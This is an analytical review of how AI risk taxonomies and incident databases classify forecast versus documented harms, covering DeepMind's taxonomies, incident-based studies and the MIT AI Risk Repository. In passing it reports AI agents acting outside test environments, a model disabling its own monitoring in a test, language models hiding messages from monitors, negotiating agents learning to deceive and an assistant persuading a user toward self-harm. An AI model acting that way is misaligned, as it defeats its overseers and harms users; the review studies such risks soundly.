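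The group also made its labels more precise by marking each example, rather than the whole risk, as real or hypothetical. Under toxic content, for instance, a real case involving child abuse imagery appears beside a hypothetical one about descriptions of gruesome acts.

The team collected the safety evaluations it knew of up to 10 October 2023 and found them unevenly spread across the new layers, with most testing capabilities. Three-quarters dealt only with text. Coverage was especially sparse for harms to human autonomy and for socioeconomic and environmental harms. Six of the ten risks the team anticipated in 2022 concern human-computer interaction or socioeconomic effects, so some may have stayed "anticipated" because researchers had few ways to measure them.

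### What became of the ten anticipated risks

The 2023 taxonomy labels its examples as real or hypothetical, which allows a first check on the 2022 forecasts. The table pairs each risk anticipated in 2022 with the closest example in the 2023 taxonomy.

| Risk anticipated in 2022 | Closest example in 2023 | Status in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring private or sensitive facts | A model leaks someone's address and card details | Real, but a leak, not an inference |
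| Helping to write code for cyber attacks | Code to hack into government systems | Hypothetical |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Imitating a trusted person's voice to obtain bank details | Real |
| Surveillance and censorship | No matching entry | None |
| Overreliance on human-like systems | Loss of critical thinking skills through heavy use | Hypothetical |
| Exploiting trust to obtain private information | No matching example | None |
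| Nudging, deception or manipulation of users | An AI assistant persuades someone to harm themselves | Real |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | Lower pay and insecure conditions for illustrators and sound designers | Real |
| Undermining creative economies | Artistic styles become more alike | Hypothetical |
| Unequal access to benefits | Better job prospects for people who have access to models | Hypothetical |

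On this count, three of the ten forecasts had a matching real-world example by October 2023. Four had only a hypothetical one, and three had no match.

Later evidence is strongest for fraud and manipulation. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers and researchers describe with 869 events in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025. It found that fraud and manipulation were common harms, and that malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents. A language model sorted the incidents into categories. On a sample of 50 risks from developers' documents, it agreed with human labels 84% of the time, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the classification of any one event.

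The 2023 label for cyber attacks is a poor guide to the situation in 2026, because models have become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. This improvement shows that the hazard exists, but a reviewer would still need a record of an attack and of the model's part in it to call the harm documented.

The economic forecasts remain open to dispute. Illustrators' lower pay is a real example, but the 2022 team had warned that commercial and social factors make it difficult to isolate the effect of language models. The example is also hard to classify, because it arguably bears out the forecast about artists' income, yet the group listed it under inequality and illustrated the damage to creative economies with a hypothetical case about style. Similarly, it is fairly easy to show that some people lack access to a model, but much harder to show that this has made them poorer.

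The evidence is weakest for surveillance, inferring private facts and using conversation to extract personal information. The categories in the incident comparison are too broad to show whether any of these harms has occurred. A lack of reports is weak evidence that they are rare, because victims may never find out. For example, a dissident may not know that the police came because a language model flagged a message.

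### Harms missing from the 2022 list

Several harms that had real examples by 2023 had no entry of their own in the 2022 taxonomy. They include fake images, video or audio of people made without their consent, the use of artists' work as training data without permission, and the exposure of data labellers to toxic material. These gaps result from the taxonomy's scope, since fake images, video and audio involve more than text, and the other two harms occur while developers are building a model. There was no lack of precedent, as people had been faking photographs and exploiting workers long before language models existed.

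Defamation and instructions for creating a biological hazard were also new entries in 2023, though the group marked its examples of both as hypothetical.

Autonomous action is a different sort of gap in the 2022 taxonomy, which describes a language model as producing text that a person then believes, suffers from or misuses. The entry on cyber attacks assumes a human attacker. The AI agents that acted outside their test environments in 2026 would have had no obvious place on the list. The taxonomy's limits on scope contributed to this gap, as did its reliance on older language technologies, which mostly answered questions and had little ability to act.

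### Why one list cannot give a hit rate

Ten entries are far too few to conclude that forecasts of this kind come true about 30% of the time. Even if they were a random and independent sample, three successes out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true rate.

The entries also overlap. Manipulation appears under both fraud and human-like systems, so a single case might count twice. The count also depends on how strictly one matches events to forecasts. The 2023 example of fraud involves an imitated voice, but the 2022 taxonomy covers only text and mainly describes personalised emails and conversations. Excluding that example would leave two matches out of ten. Keeping it, and also counting the illustrators' lower pay as a match for the forecast about creative work, would give four.

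The team set no deadlines for its forecasts, so none can be proved wrong, and it didn't state what event would confirm each one. It also set aside risks that depended on distant capabilities, which left the forecasts most likely to come true soon. There is no record of the ideas it rejected, so nobody can check whether those would have been more or less accurate.

The incident comparison is also limited by its categories. Rao and colleagues sorted events using the DeepMind taxonomy and the one in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which started from DeepMind's categories. Sorting events into categories drawn from a forecast can show which categories many events fall into, but it is a poor way to find harms that the forecasters missed.

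### Whether the label invites readers to discount a risk

One objection to the scheme is that readers will treat "anticipated" as "not a problem yet". The team's presentation gives them some reason to. In the 2021 report, the team noted beside each observed risk that it "needs a mitigation strategy", and beside each anticipated risk called for further analysis. In 2022, the team gave the observed risks their own discussions of evidence and mitigation, but covered the anticipated ones more briefly and without a mitigation section of their own. A busy product team could reasonably take this as advice to wait, which would be damaging if the harm were severe and hard to reverse.

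It is unclear whether readers actually respond like this. Rao and colleagues found that developers and researchers both paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which the DeepMind team had marked as anticipated. This finding fits the objection, but both groups also neglected misinformation, which the team had marked as observed from the start. Rao and colleagues suggest a different cause, that these harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour.

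The case for labels is easier to demonstrate. Without a label, readers could mistake the forecast about artists' income for an observed harm. It would also be much harder to check later which predictions had come true.

On balance, the labels seem worth keeping, and the objection applies better to the urgency the team attached to them. How soon somebody should act depends partly on how severe a risk is, which the labels leave out. A risk with thin evidence can still justify a precaution that takes little effort. For malicious uses in general, Weidinger and colleagues recommended controlling access to models and monitoring how people use them, and a developer can do both before the first attack.

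## Taxonomies built from incident reports

A taxonomy can avoid having to label forecasts by leaving them out. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) applies a very strict inclusion rule, counting a risk as "existing" only if somebody has already observed it in practice and it has harmed people, organisations or the environment.

The team chose the term to contrast with existential risk. They accept that long-term planning needs some work on existential threats, but argue that existing risks deserve attention because they have already hurt people, will probably keep doing so, and can build up into something worse. There is a separate dispute over whether governments should wait for evidence of harm before acting.

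### 499 incidents involving generative AI

The researchers, all at Carnegie Mellon University, drew on two public collections of news stories and other reports, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. From the combined list, they kept 499 incidents in which they judged a generative system, one that produces text, images, audio or video, to be at fault. They left out the OECD's incident monitor because software curates it and its definition of an incident is broader.

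Two of the researchers coded the incidents. They took their starting list of harms from the DeepMind group's 2023 taxonomy and the AIAAIC taxonomy, so the vocabulary came partly from literature reviews. They practised together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. For each incident they recorded the type of output, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms, and every contributing failure. If there were more than two harms, they kept the two they considered most severe.

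| Category | Times coded | Leading harm |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 178 | Impersonation or identity theft (108) |
| Political and economic | 106 | Political manipulation or interference (95) |
| Misinformation | 84 | Spreading false beliefs (68) |
| Societal and cultural | 80 | Overburdening ecosystems (26) |
| Reputational | 80 | Loss of confidence or trust (58) |
| Representation and toxicity | 71 | Toxic content (48) |
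| Psychological | 69 | Sexualisation (46) |
| Financial and business | 62 | Loss of money or earnings (52) |
| Privacy and security | 47 | Cyberattacks (joint highest, 11) |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 14 | Erosion of due process (13) |
| Physical | 9 | Loss of life (5) |
| Environmental | 2 | Pollution and energy use (1 each) |

The counts add up to 802 because many incidents involve two harms. The paper's text mentions 41 specific harms, but its diagram shows 48. None of them involves a system escaping its operators' control. In the largest category, "autonomy" means people's autonomy, and all but one of the 178 entries concern impersonation or the loss of rights over creative work and likenesses.

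The team also sorted the causes into 14 failure modes. Malicious use was the most common, with 198 incidents, many of them deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people). Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a faked pornographic image. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents across all kinds of AI found that most harms fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. That is plausible, but the earlier study used a language model to classify incidents, so the difference in results may be partly due to method.

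The incident reports also revealed a harm that the team had not found in earlier taxonomies. Several magazines closed their online submission pages after poor machine-written stories overwhelmed their editors. The team named this harm "overburdening ecosystems" and found 26 cases. Earlier work had raised concerns about AI's long-term effect on human creativity, but had missed the immediate burden on people who have to sort machine-made work from the rest.

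### How strict the rule was in practice

The definition requires that harm has happened, but the paper describes only one screening step, a check that a generative system was at fault. Otherwise the team relied on the two databases, both of which accept some cases in which nobody was hurt.

The reports often didn't make clear whether there had been any harm. In those cases, the coders coded the incident as if the worst case had happened. In one report, a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down. It was unclear whether a vet would have agreed, so the coders assumed the advice was wrong and the user had suffered significant harm. The paper doesn't state how many incidents they treated this way, so the table mixes confirmed harms with an unknown number of assumed ones.

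The published taxonomy is stricter than the definition in another respect, because it leaves out any harm in the codebook that the team never applied to an incident. A reader who sees only the diagram can't tell whether the coders looked for a missing harm and didn't find it or never considered it, though the full codebook is public.

### What happens to a near miss

Other incident taxonomies include harm that has not happened. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out a framework for CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. For an AI harm to exist under this framework, an entity must experience a harm event or harm issue that is directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. A harm event is one in which harm definitely occurred, while a harm issue is one in which it did not but reasonably could have. A near miss is a harm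 issue in which the danger was imminent.

Their example is a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. The table shows how four sets of rules would treat it. Li and colleagues studied only generative systems, so the table applies their definition to a case outside their sample. The column for the AI Incident Database uses the editors' definitions from *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024).

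| What happens | Li and colleagues | CSET framework | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car injures a pedestrian | Included | Harm event | Incident | Actual harm |
| The pedestrian jumps clear | Excluded | Near miss | Incident | Potential harm |
| The junction is empty | Excluded | Harm issue | Issue, held separately | Potential harm, if reports suggest harm is reasonably likely |

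The AIAAIC labels come from *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, which more than 25 volunteers developed using over 1,500 incidents and issues. The taxonomy has nine types of harm and 69 subcategories. An annotator marks a harm as actual if public sources explicitly state that it occurred, and as potential if they suggest that it is reasonably likely. The label therefore depends partly on how cautiously a journalist worded the story. The volunteers deliberately focused their first version on near-term risks and documented harms, so the "potential" label was not meant to cover distant ones.

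In the CSET framework, Hoffmann and Frase count "snow-blindness", the tendency of self-driving cars to lose track of lanes and obstacles in bad weather, as a harm issue even when developers discover it in testing. By the same reasoning, a model disabling its own monitoring in a laboratory test could also count. A prediction about a system nobody has built probably could not, because there would be no behaviour to link to the harm.

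These distinctions are hard to apply to real reports. CSET's annotators labelled 100 incidents with an earlier version of the taxonomy, which required them to judge whether each one had caused harm or nearly done so. According to the AI Incident Database, they recorded 41 harms, 15 near misses and 44 cases that were unclear or unknown. A team that insists on proof of harm would have to discard those 44 or guess, which helps explain why Li and colleagues adopted their worst-case rule.

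A stricter definition also removes more incidents from some fields than from others. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* compare all annotated incidents with those that meet CSET's definition of AI harm. In law enforcement, 14 of 16 incidents qualified, but in education only 6 of 15 did. Law enforcement therefore has more than twice as many qualifying incidents as education, although the two fields have almost equal numbers in the full set.

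### From an event to a database entry

An event has to reach the database before any of a taxonomy's rules can apply to it. Somebody must notice the harm, connect it to an AI system and report it publicly. Then somebody must submit the report, and an editor must accept it.

Differences in the chance of passing each step multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a celebrity deepfake has an 80% chance of passing each of the five steps, and an unfair rejection by a hiring algorithm has a 40% chance. About 33% of the deepfakes would reach the database, but only about 1% of the rejections. If the two harms were equally common, the database would hold 32 deepfakes for every unfair rejection.

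Many victims never notice the harm. Google showed advertisements for criminal-record checks more often when people searched for names associated with Black Americans. A person whose name triggered such an advertisement could hardly have known that other names triggered them less often, and it took a study of many searches to establish the pattern.

Connecting a harm to AI can be harder still. For decades, a popular formula for estimating kidney function included an adjustment for race that understated the risk to Black patients and probably affected the care of tens of thousands. Hoffmann and Frase exclude it because they don't consider such a formula to be AI. Even when the system clearly is AI, an editor has to judge whether the harm would have happened without it. Paeth and colleagues point out that this is sometimes impossible to know.

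Incident reporting depends mainly on journalists, and Hoffmann and Frase warn that the AI Incident Database probably overrepresents newsworthy harms and underrepresents incidents from before deployment. Companies have little incentive to publicise failures that could expose them to lawsuits or bad press. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that neither developers nor users of AI report enough of them.

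Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its staff also look for new incidents. As of March 2023, more than 99% of its reports were in English. A harm in a country with little English-language press is therefore much less likely to be recorded, however serious it is.

Editors decide what counts as one incident. The Dutch tax authority, using a risk model, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Many fell into debt, and some had their children taken into care. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the scandal, alongside separate entries for individual car crashes. Counts also vary with the method of collection. The OECD's mostly automated monitor was adding about 330 reports a month when the AI Incident Database held 1,140 incidents in total, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking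 Ramps Up*.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident in the AI Incident Database. Its guide, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy*, has 13 categories of harm, ten of them based on CSET's work, and five levels of severity. The guide warns that reporting is voluntary and that some sampling bias is inevitable. It also states that the scale can't capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as worker displacement, because it rates individual incidents. Low ratings also need careful interpretation, because the lowest level, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that type.

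The database includes some diffuse harms. Its editors accepted a report that YouTube had recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result, although it was unclear whether any individual viewer had been harmed. But Paeth and colleagues consider society-wide cases like this among the hardest to analyse and compare. The case also reached the database because somebody had found a pattern that could be reported as one event, which may never happen with the loss of work to AI across thousands of firms.

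### What companies tell their investors

Companies know about failures that journalists never hear of, so their own documents might fill the gaps. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested this for US-listed companies in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*. They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and could match 307 of them to 21 companies. For each matched incident, they searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission over the following 12 months.

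The filings specifically identified 4 of the 307 incidents (1.3%, 95% confidence interval 0.4% to 3.3%). For three more, the filings mentioned a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit, but did not describe the incident in enough detail to identify it. When Chincholikar and Chawla re-examined those three, they moved one into the first group, bringing that group to five. For 278 incidents they found only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and for the remaining 22 they found nothing related. To check the search, they read every relevant filing for 40 of the undisclosed incidents and found no missed disclosures.

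The few companies that disclosed an incident had mostly suffered a financial loss or faced formal legal action. Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million related to Cruise, its self-driving car business.

This doesn't show that the other companies broke the law. They have to tell investors what is material, meaning important to an investment decision, and an incident can hurt someone badly without affecting a large company's accounts. The sample is also narrow, as Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents. Because every incident was already public, the study can't measure how many harms never reach a database. It does show that a reviewer who relied on these filings would miss nearly all the incidents the press had covered.

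*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined over 30,000 filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. A taxonomy based on such filings would contain many possible harms and hardly any documented ones, whereas the usual complaint about literature reviews is that they favour documented harms.

### What developers and researchers overlook

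Documents written without incident data also have gaps. The AI Model Risk Catalog, by Rao and colleagues, measures some of these gaps by comparing three sources. The first, representing developers' views, is a set of 461,181 model cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Model cards are documents that describe a model and its limits. Only 64,116 of them had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. The second source, representing researchers' views, is a set of 967 risks from an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The third is the AI Incident Database.

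| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44% of the risks they mentioned) and technical failures (37%). Both were also common among incidents, at 27% and 24%. But malicious use's share of the risks developers mentioned was less than a fifth of its share of incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents.

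The percentages don't all measure the same thing. Those in the developers' column are based on 37,401 mentions of risk, including duplicates, so a paragraph that thousands of people copied counts thousands of times. Those in the researchers' column are based on entries in published frameworks, and a framework may give one entry each to a fraud that happens daily and an unlikely catastrophe.

The gap between researchers and incidents on malicious use, 17% against 22%, is also less certain than it looks, because a language model classified the incidents while people classified the researchers' risks. When Rao and colleagues tested the model on those 967 risks, it wrongly placed 32 of them, about 3%, under malicious use. A similar error among the incidents could explain much of the five-point difference, but it would be too small to explain the developers' 4% or the researchers' shortfall on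 misinformation.

The researchers' share for socioeconomic and environmental harm was more than four times the incidents' share. Researchers may worry too much about these harms, or the database may record too few of them. Rao and colleagues favour the second explanation, because slow, systemic harms are harder to trace and less likely to make the news. They can't settle the question with their data, because the completeness of the incident record is itself in doubt.

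The same problem affects the count for loss of control. Cases of AI pursuing its own goals made up less than 1% of the incidents, but the data end in January 2025, before AI agents acted outside their test environments in 2026. The low count is therefore weak evidence about the risk from later systems.

### Present harms that leave no incident

Li and colleagues coded job loss, addiction, over-reliance and excessive energy use once each among their 499 incidents. These counts don't show that the harms are rare. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and the AIAAIC repository's definition adds that it is "sudden", so a harm that accumulates over months or years is unlikely to appear. The team also chose not to infer long-term effects from individual cases. For example, they considered it too speculative to treat a copyright dispute as a sign that artists' work was losing value.

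Other harms are missing because they stay private. A user who becomes dependent on a chatbot, for example, may tell nobody. Li and colleagues expect that students and employees who use AI without permission often hide it, and that companies rarely publish the problems they find while building and testing a system.

People also disagree about whether some incidents caused harm. A Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed the action. Hoffmann and Frase note that some people would call this an inconvenience, while others might say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. Their annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms than about injuries or financial losses. When Hoffmann and Frase adapted the framework for the AI Incident Database, they tracked only three kinds of intangible harm: harmful content,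 discrimination, and violations of rights or democratic norms. They chose these partly because each was relatively easy to assess, and left privacy and psychological harm for possible later editions.

Incident records can omit these slow, private and contested harms even though they are happening now, just as they omit a future loss of control. A taxonomy built from incident reports is therefore biased against some present harms as well as future ones, and adding forecasts would correct only part of that bias.

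Better reporting would help most with private harms. MITRE, a US non-profit, has opened a site where companies can report AI incidents in confidence. The Future Society, another non-profit, wants a national database like those for aviation accidents and faulty medical devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Paeth and colleagues warn that even a legal duty to report would leave gaps, because companies may not have kept the records investigators need. Such a duty would also do little to reveal slow harms, which are more likely to show up in employment statistics, electricity records and studies that follow the same people for years.

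## The MIT AI Risk Repository, a review of 74 risk frameworks

About 7% of the entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that researchers compiled from published lists of AI risks, concern AI systems pursuing goals of their own. Fewer than 1% of the events in the AI Incident Database involved such a system. The repository also has categories for dangerous capabilities and for the welfare of AI systems. Because it is a literature review that covers these subjects, it is the strongest counterexample to the claim that such reviews overlook the risks of systems nobody has deployed.

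*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) described the repository's first version. A later version, *The AI risk repository* (2026), published in the journal *Patterns*, covers 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, meaning taxonomies and other structured lists of risks. The frameworks include the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues, all three frameworks from the DeepMind group, and the incident study by Li and colleagues, so the repository is partly a review of other reviews.

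### From 17,288 records to 74 frameworks

The team defined an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with the development or deployment of AI. Unlike Shelby and colleagues' definition of harm, this one doesn't require a victim.

In April 2024, the team searched Scopus, a large index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers. A record had to contain a term for AI, one of the words "framework", "taxonomy" or "review", and one of the words "risk", "harm" or "hazard", so a paper on AI safety could match without using the word "harm". The terms for AI included "artificial general intelligence" and "AGI", which are common in writing about future systems.

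The search found 17,288 records, of which two researchers screened 7,945. They used active learning, in which software uses the screeners' earlier decisions to rank the remaining records by likely relevance. They stopped when several conditions were met, including a run of 50 irrelevant records.

This procedure nearly missed an important paper. The team had chosen four key papers that the screening should find. The software brought up three but placed the fourth several thousand records further down the queue. The team blamed a bug, switched to a different model, and found the missing paper within the first two records. But they noticed the problem only because they already knew the paper existed. An unfamiliar paper on an unfamiliar risk could have stayed in the queue.

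The team read 91 documents in full and included 43 in the first version. According to the team's list of sources, 21 of these came from the database search, 13 from citation searches and nine from expert suggestions. All 31 documents added since then also came through expert consultation, so experts account for 40 of the 74.

The experts' suggestions included *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* and *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, both from 2023. The second paper is the main source for the repository's account of dangerous capabilities. So the repository's coverage of future risks depends heavily on consultation, the stage that Arksey and O'Malley made optional. But many of the experts had written frameworks that the team had already included, so they may have overlooked some of the same risks that those frameworks omit.

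### Best-fit framework synthesis

To sort the risks, the team used best-fit framework synthesis, which combines a fixed list of codes with codes developed from the texts. It has four steps:

1. Choose the existing taxonomy that best suits the purpose.
2. Code the collected risks against it.
3. Look for themes among the risks that don't fit, and change the taxonomy to make room for them.
4. Repeat until every relevant risk has a place.

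Slattery and colleagues did this twice because they had collected two kinds of framework. Some explained how, when or why a risk arises, while others named particular hazards and harms. The team could not combine the two in one list, so it built a separate taxonomy for each.

The team started its classification of causes from Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI, which sorted risks by whether a system became dangerous before or after deployment, and by whether the cause was deliberate action, a mistake, the environment or the system itself. After three rounds of changes, the team classified each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each of these criteria has an "other" option for unclear cases.

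The team started its list of hazards and harms from the DeepMind group's 2022 taxonomy, which was highly cited and among the most comprehensive they had found. The DeepMind group had deliberately left out loss of control, so its taxonomy was a poor starting point for covering that risk. The table shows how the list changed.

| Stage | Risks coded | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | Six areas containing 20 risks |
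| First revision | 100 | A seventh area for AI capability and safety, including misaligned goals, unreliability, opacity, AI sentience and autonomous weapons; new categories elsewhere for attacks on AI systems, competition between developers and governance failure |
| Second revision | 100 more | Wording broadened beyond language models; AI welfare and rights kept as a category; autonomous weapons moved under malicious use |
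| Third revision | The remaining 577 | Dangerous capabilities separated from misaligned goals |
| Version 3, April 2025 | Newly added frameworks | Multi-agent risks added |

The current taxonomy has 24 categories in seven domains. The third revision matters most for undeployed systems. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what a system could do, such as hack into computers, deceive people or copy itself, rather than how it behaves, which falls under "misaligned goals". A taxonomy like Li and colleagues' would have no place for a capability that had not yet harmed anyone.

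The AI welfare category began with even less support. Only one of the original 43 documents, a 2016 literature review by Terri Meek and others, discussed it. The team called AI welfare a "minor theme" but kept the category because best-fit synthesis continues until every relevant risk has a place, so a single entry that fits nowhere can require a change to the framework.

The method still leaves room for judgement, because a team can stretch an old category instead of adding a new one. In December 2024, the repository added a framework devoted entirely to the harm AI could do to animals, and the team coded it under the existing category of socioeconomic and environmental harms.

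Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy they started from acts as a "lens". Six of the seven domains still follow the DeepMind group's areas quite closely. Much of what that group left out is in the seventh domain, which ranges from software that fails in unusual conditions to the possible suffering of AI systems. Slattery's team put AI welfare there, arguing that "safety" could cover protecting AI systems from humans as well as humans from AI systems. If they had started from a taxonomy written by safety researchers, they might have divided misaligned goals into several categories and put discrimination and toxic content into one.

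The repository has no category called "loss of control". It puts systems that resist being shut down under misaligned goals, and the skills that would help them resist under dangerous capabilities. A third category, "loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people and organisations that hand over too many decisions to AI, and also includes material from Shelby and colleagues. Readers have to look in three places, but the categories at least separate users' loss of autonomy from operators' loss of control.

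### What the rules still filter out

The team accepts only documents that propose their own framework. It excludes commentaries, theses, book chapters and anything not in English, as well as documents about a single country, industry, AI tool or category of risk.

After registering its plan for the review, the team added the single-category rule to keep only the most relevant documents. The rule makes sense for a team that wants broad lists, but it works against new dangers, because the first paper on a danger is usually about that danger alone. The danger can enter the repository only after somebody includes it in a broader list and somebody brings that list to the team's attention. The rule therefore selects risks that are familiar enough to appear in a general survey, whether or not the harm has happened.

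ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported the team's warning that the database might miss emerging risks and risks specific to one field.

The team doesn't always enforce the rule. It included the framework on animals, which covers one kind of harm, and a 2025 report on interactions between AI systems. These exceptions made the repository more complete, but outsiders can't predict from the published rules whether the team will accept a specialist paper. The team does keep a public record of what it includes and excludes, so anyone can check its decisions afterwards.

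The team now rejects most of the documents people suggest. It accepted 22 of the 44 it received between May 2024 and March 2025, but nine of the 78 it received between March and December 2025. The figures don't show how many of the rejected documents described a new risk, and many may have repeated older lists.

### How multi-agent risks got in

Multi-agent risks come from AI systems interacting with one another, and systems that are safe individually can be dangerous together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a taxonomy of these risks with three main types of failure (Cooperative AI Foundation, *New Report*). In miscoordination, systems with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, systems fail to cooperate because their goals differ. In collusion, systems cooperate when they shouldn't, for example to keep prices high.

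Slattery and colleagues give an example of miscoordination from the report. Some driving models had learned American customs for making way for emergency vehicles, and others had learned Indian ones. Together they blocked the emergency vehicle in 77.5% of the scenarios, although both sets of customs are meant to clear a path. The result is evidence of a hazard, but no ambulance was actually delayed.

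The repository had no category for multi-agent risks in December 2024. Hammond and colleagues submitted their report on these risks on 19 February 2025, and the version of the repository released that April included the new category. Two months is fast for a literature review, but research on these risks was older, so the interval measures only how quickly the team responded to one large report.

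In describing collusion, the team also cites a February 2024 study by Sumeet Motwani and others, in which language models exchanged hidden messages that equally capable monitoring systems failed to detect. Measured from that study, the delay was about 14 months. The 2017 experiment in which two negotiating agents learned to deceive arguably belongs to the same subject, and starting there would make the delay more than seven years. The delay depends on when scattered results became a recognisable risk, so no single figure is right.

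The delay also depends on which documents people happen to suggest. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a research agenda from April 2024, discusses safety failures among multiple agents as one of many topics. It was broad enough to pass the single-category rule, but it did not enter the repository until December 2025, about 20 months after publication. If the December 2024 update had included it, the repository might have added the category four months earlier.

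Even now, only five frameworks (7%) cover multi-agent risks. Two (3%), the 2016 review and a 2024 review of systemic risks, cover AI welfare.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's team planned in *Repository Updates* (2024) to publish an update every quarter in 2025. *Repository Update* (2025) lists two for that year, in April and December. In June 2026, the project's website, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, still gave the total as 74 frameworks, none published later than 2025, so the repository did not cover dangers first described in 2026.

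### What the deployment labels mean

The repository labels 62% of its risks "post-deployment" and 13% "pre-deployment", with the other 25% unclear or covering both. The labels refer to the stage in a system's life at which the risk would arise. That system may not exist yet, so the figures don't show that the literature concentrates on systems already in use.

Slattery and colleagues count a system as deployed once end users, not just its developers, are using it. They give the risk that someone might use AI to create biological weapons as an example of a post-deployment risk. If a superhuman system were released in 2040 and seized power a year later, that would also be a post-deployment risk. They classify bad code that leaves a model open to attack as a pre-deployment risk, although programmers routinely write bad code.

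The post-deployment label is a poor guide to how well a harm is documented. The team applied it to 94% of the entries on fraud and scams and 83% of those on multi-agent risks. Fraud is among the best-documented harms in the incident databases, while much of the concern about multi-agent systems is still based on experiments and forecasts.

ITPro made a similar mistake when it covered the first version. It reported that 65% of the risks emerged during deployment and explained this as "we didn't know this would happen until it did". The label doesn't record when anyone learned of a risk, and many entries are warnings about things that had not happened.

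The DeepMind group marked every risk in its taxonomy as observed or anticipated, which could have helped avoid this confusion. Slattery and colleagues reproduced those marks in the supplement to their paper, but didn't carry them over into their own taxonomies. Users can therefore filter the database by cause, intention, timing and subject, but not by whether the harm has ever occurred. Each entry includes a quotation and a page number, so users can check the source, but doing that for all 1,725 entries would be a research project.

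Labelling each risk by whether the harm has happened would not have been simple, because the team coded risks as their sources presented them, and many sources don't include this information. The labels would also have gone out of date as new incidents occurred. Still, labelling even half of the entries would have helped people separate predicted harms from documented ones.

### Why the number of entries is not a weight

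AI system safety, failures and limitations is the largest of the seven domains. When the repository held 65 frameworks, the domain contained 26% of all entries, and three-quarters of the frameworks mentioned it. This rebuts the charge that literature reviews have no room for AI safety. But the domain's share of entries doesn't measure how much of the danger from AI lies there, or even how much of the literature is about future systems. Its largest category, lack of capability or robustness, had 9% of all entries and includes many ordinary software failures. The categories for misaligned goals and dangerous capabilities together had about 11%.

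An entry is one category or subcategory in a framework, so a framework that divides a subject into 30 parts contributes 30 times as many entries as one that covers it in a paragraph. The table, which also uses the 65-framework version, compares each category's share of entries with the share of frameworks that mention it.

| Category | Share of entries | Share of frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to toxic content | 8% | 33% |
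| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 6% | 63% |
| Multi-agent risks | 3% | 5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 21% |

Multi-agent risks have about three times as many entries in the repository as competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race one another and cut corners on safety. But competitive dynamics appear in about four times as many frameworks. Neither count measures how dangerous the risks are.

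One or two detailed frameworks can change the totals considerably. The nine frameworks added in April 2025 contributed about 600 entries, or about 67 each, compared with about 200, or about 22 each, from the nine added that December. An organisation that allocated its safety budget by share of entries would have had to revise it in April because a few frameworks listed many risks.

The repository also counts some risks more than once because it includes several documents from the same group. It has three taxonomies from the DeepMind group, two versions of a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and both the interim and the full edition of the first *International AI Safety Report*. Several other frameworks are themselves literature reviews that draw on the same papers. Ten entries on one risk may therefore come from two or three original arguments.

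Small categories have the opposite problem. The published percentages for AI welfare are all thirds, which suggests that the category contains only three entries. One more framework that discussed the subject in detail could double that number, even if nothing about AI systems had changed.

The repository does not record how likely or how severe each risk is. An expert who reviewed the taxonomy of causes during its development suggested adding both, because they matter greatly to policy. The team left this for later work, and researchers have since asked experts to rate the repository's categories.

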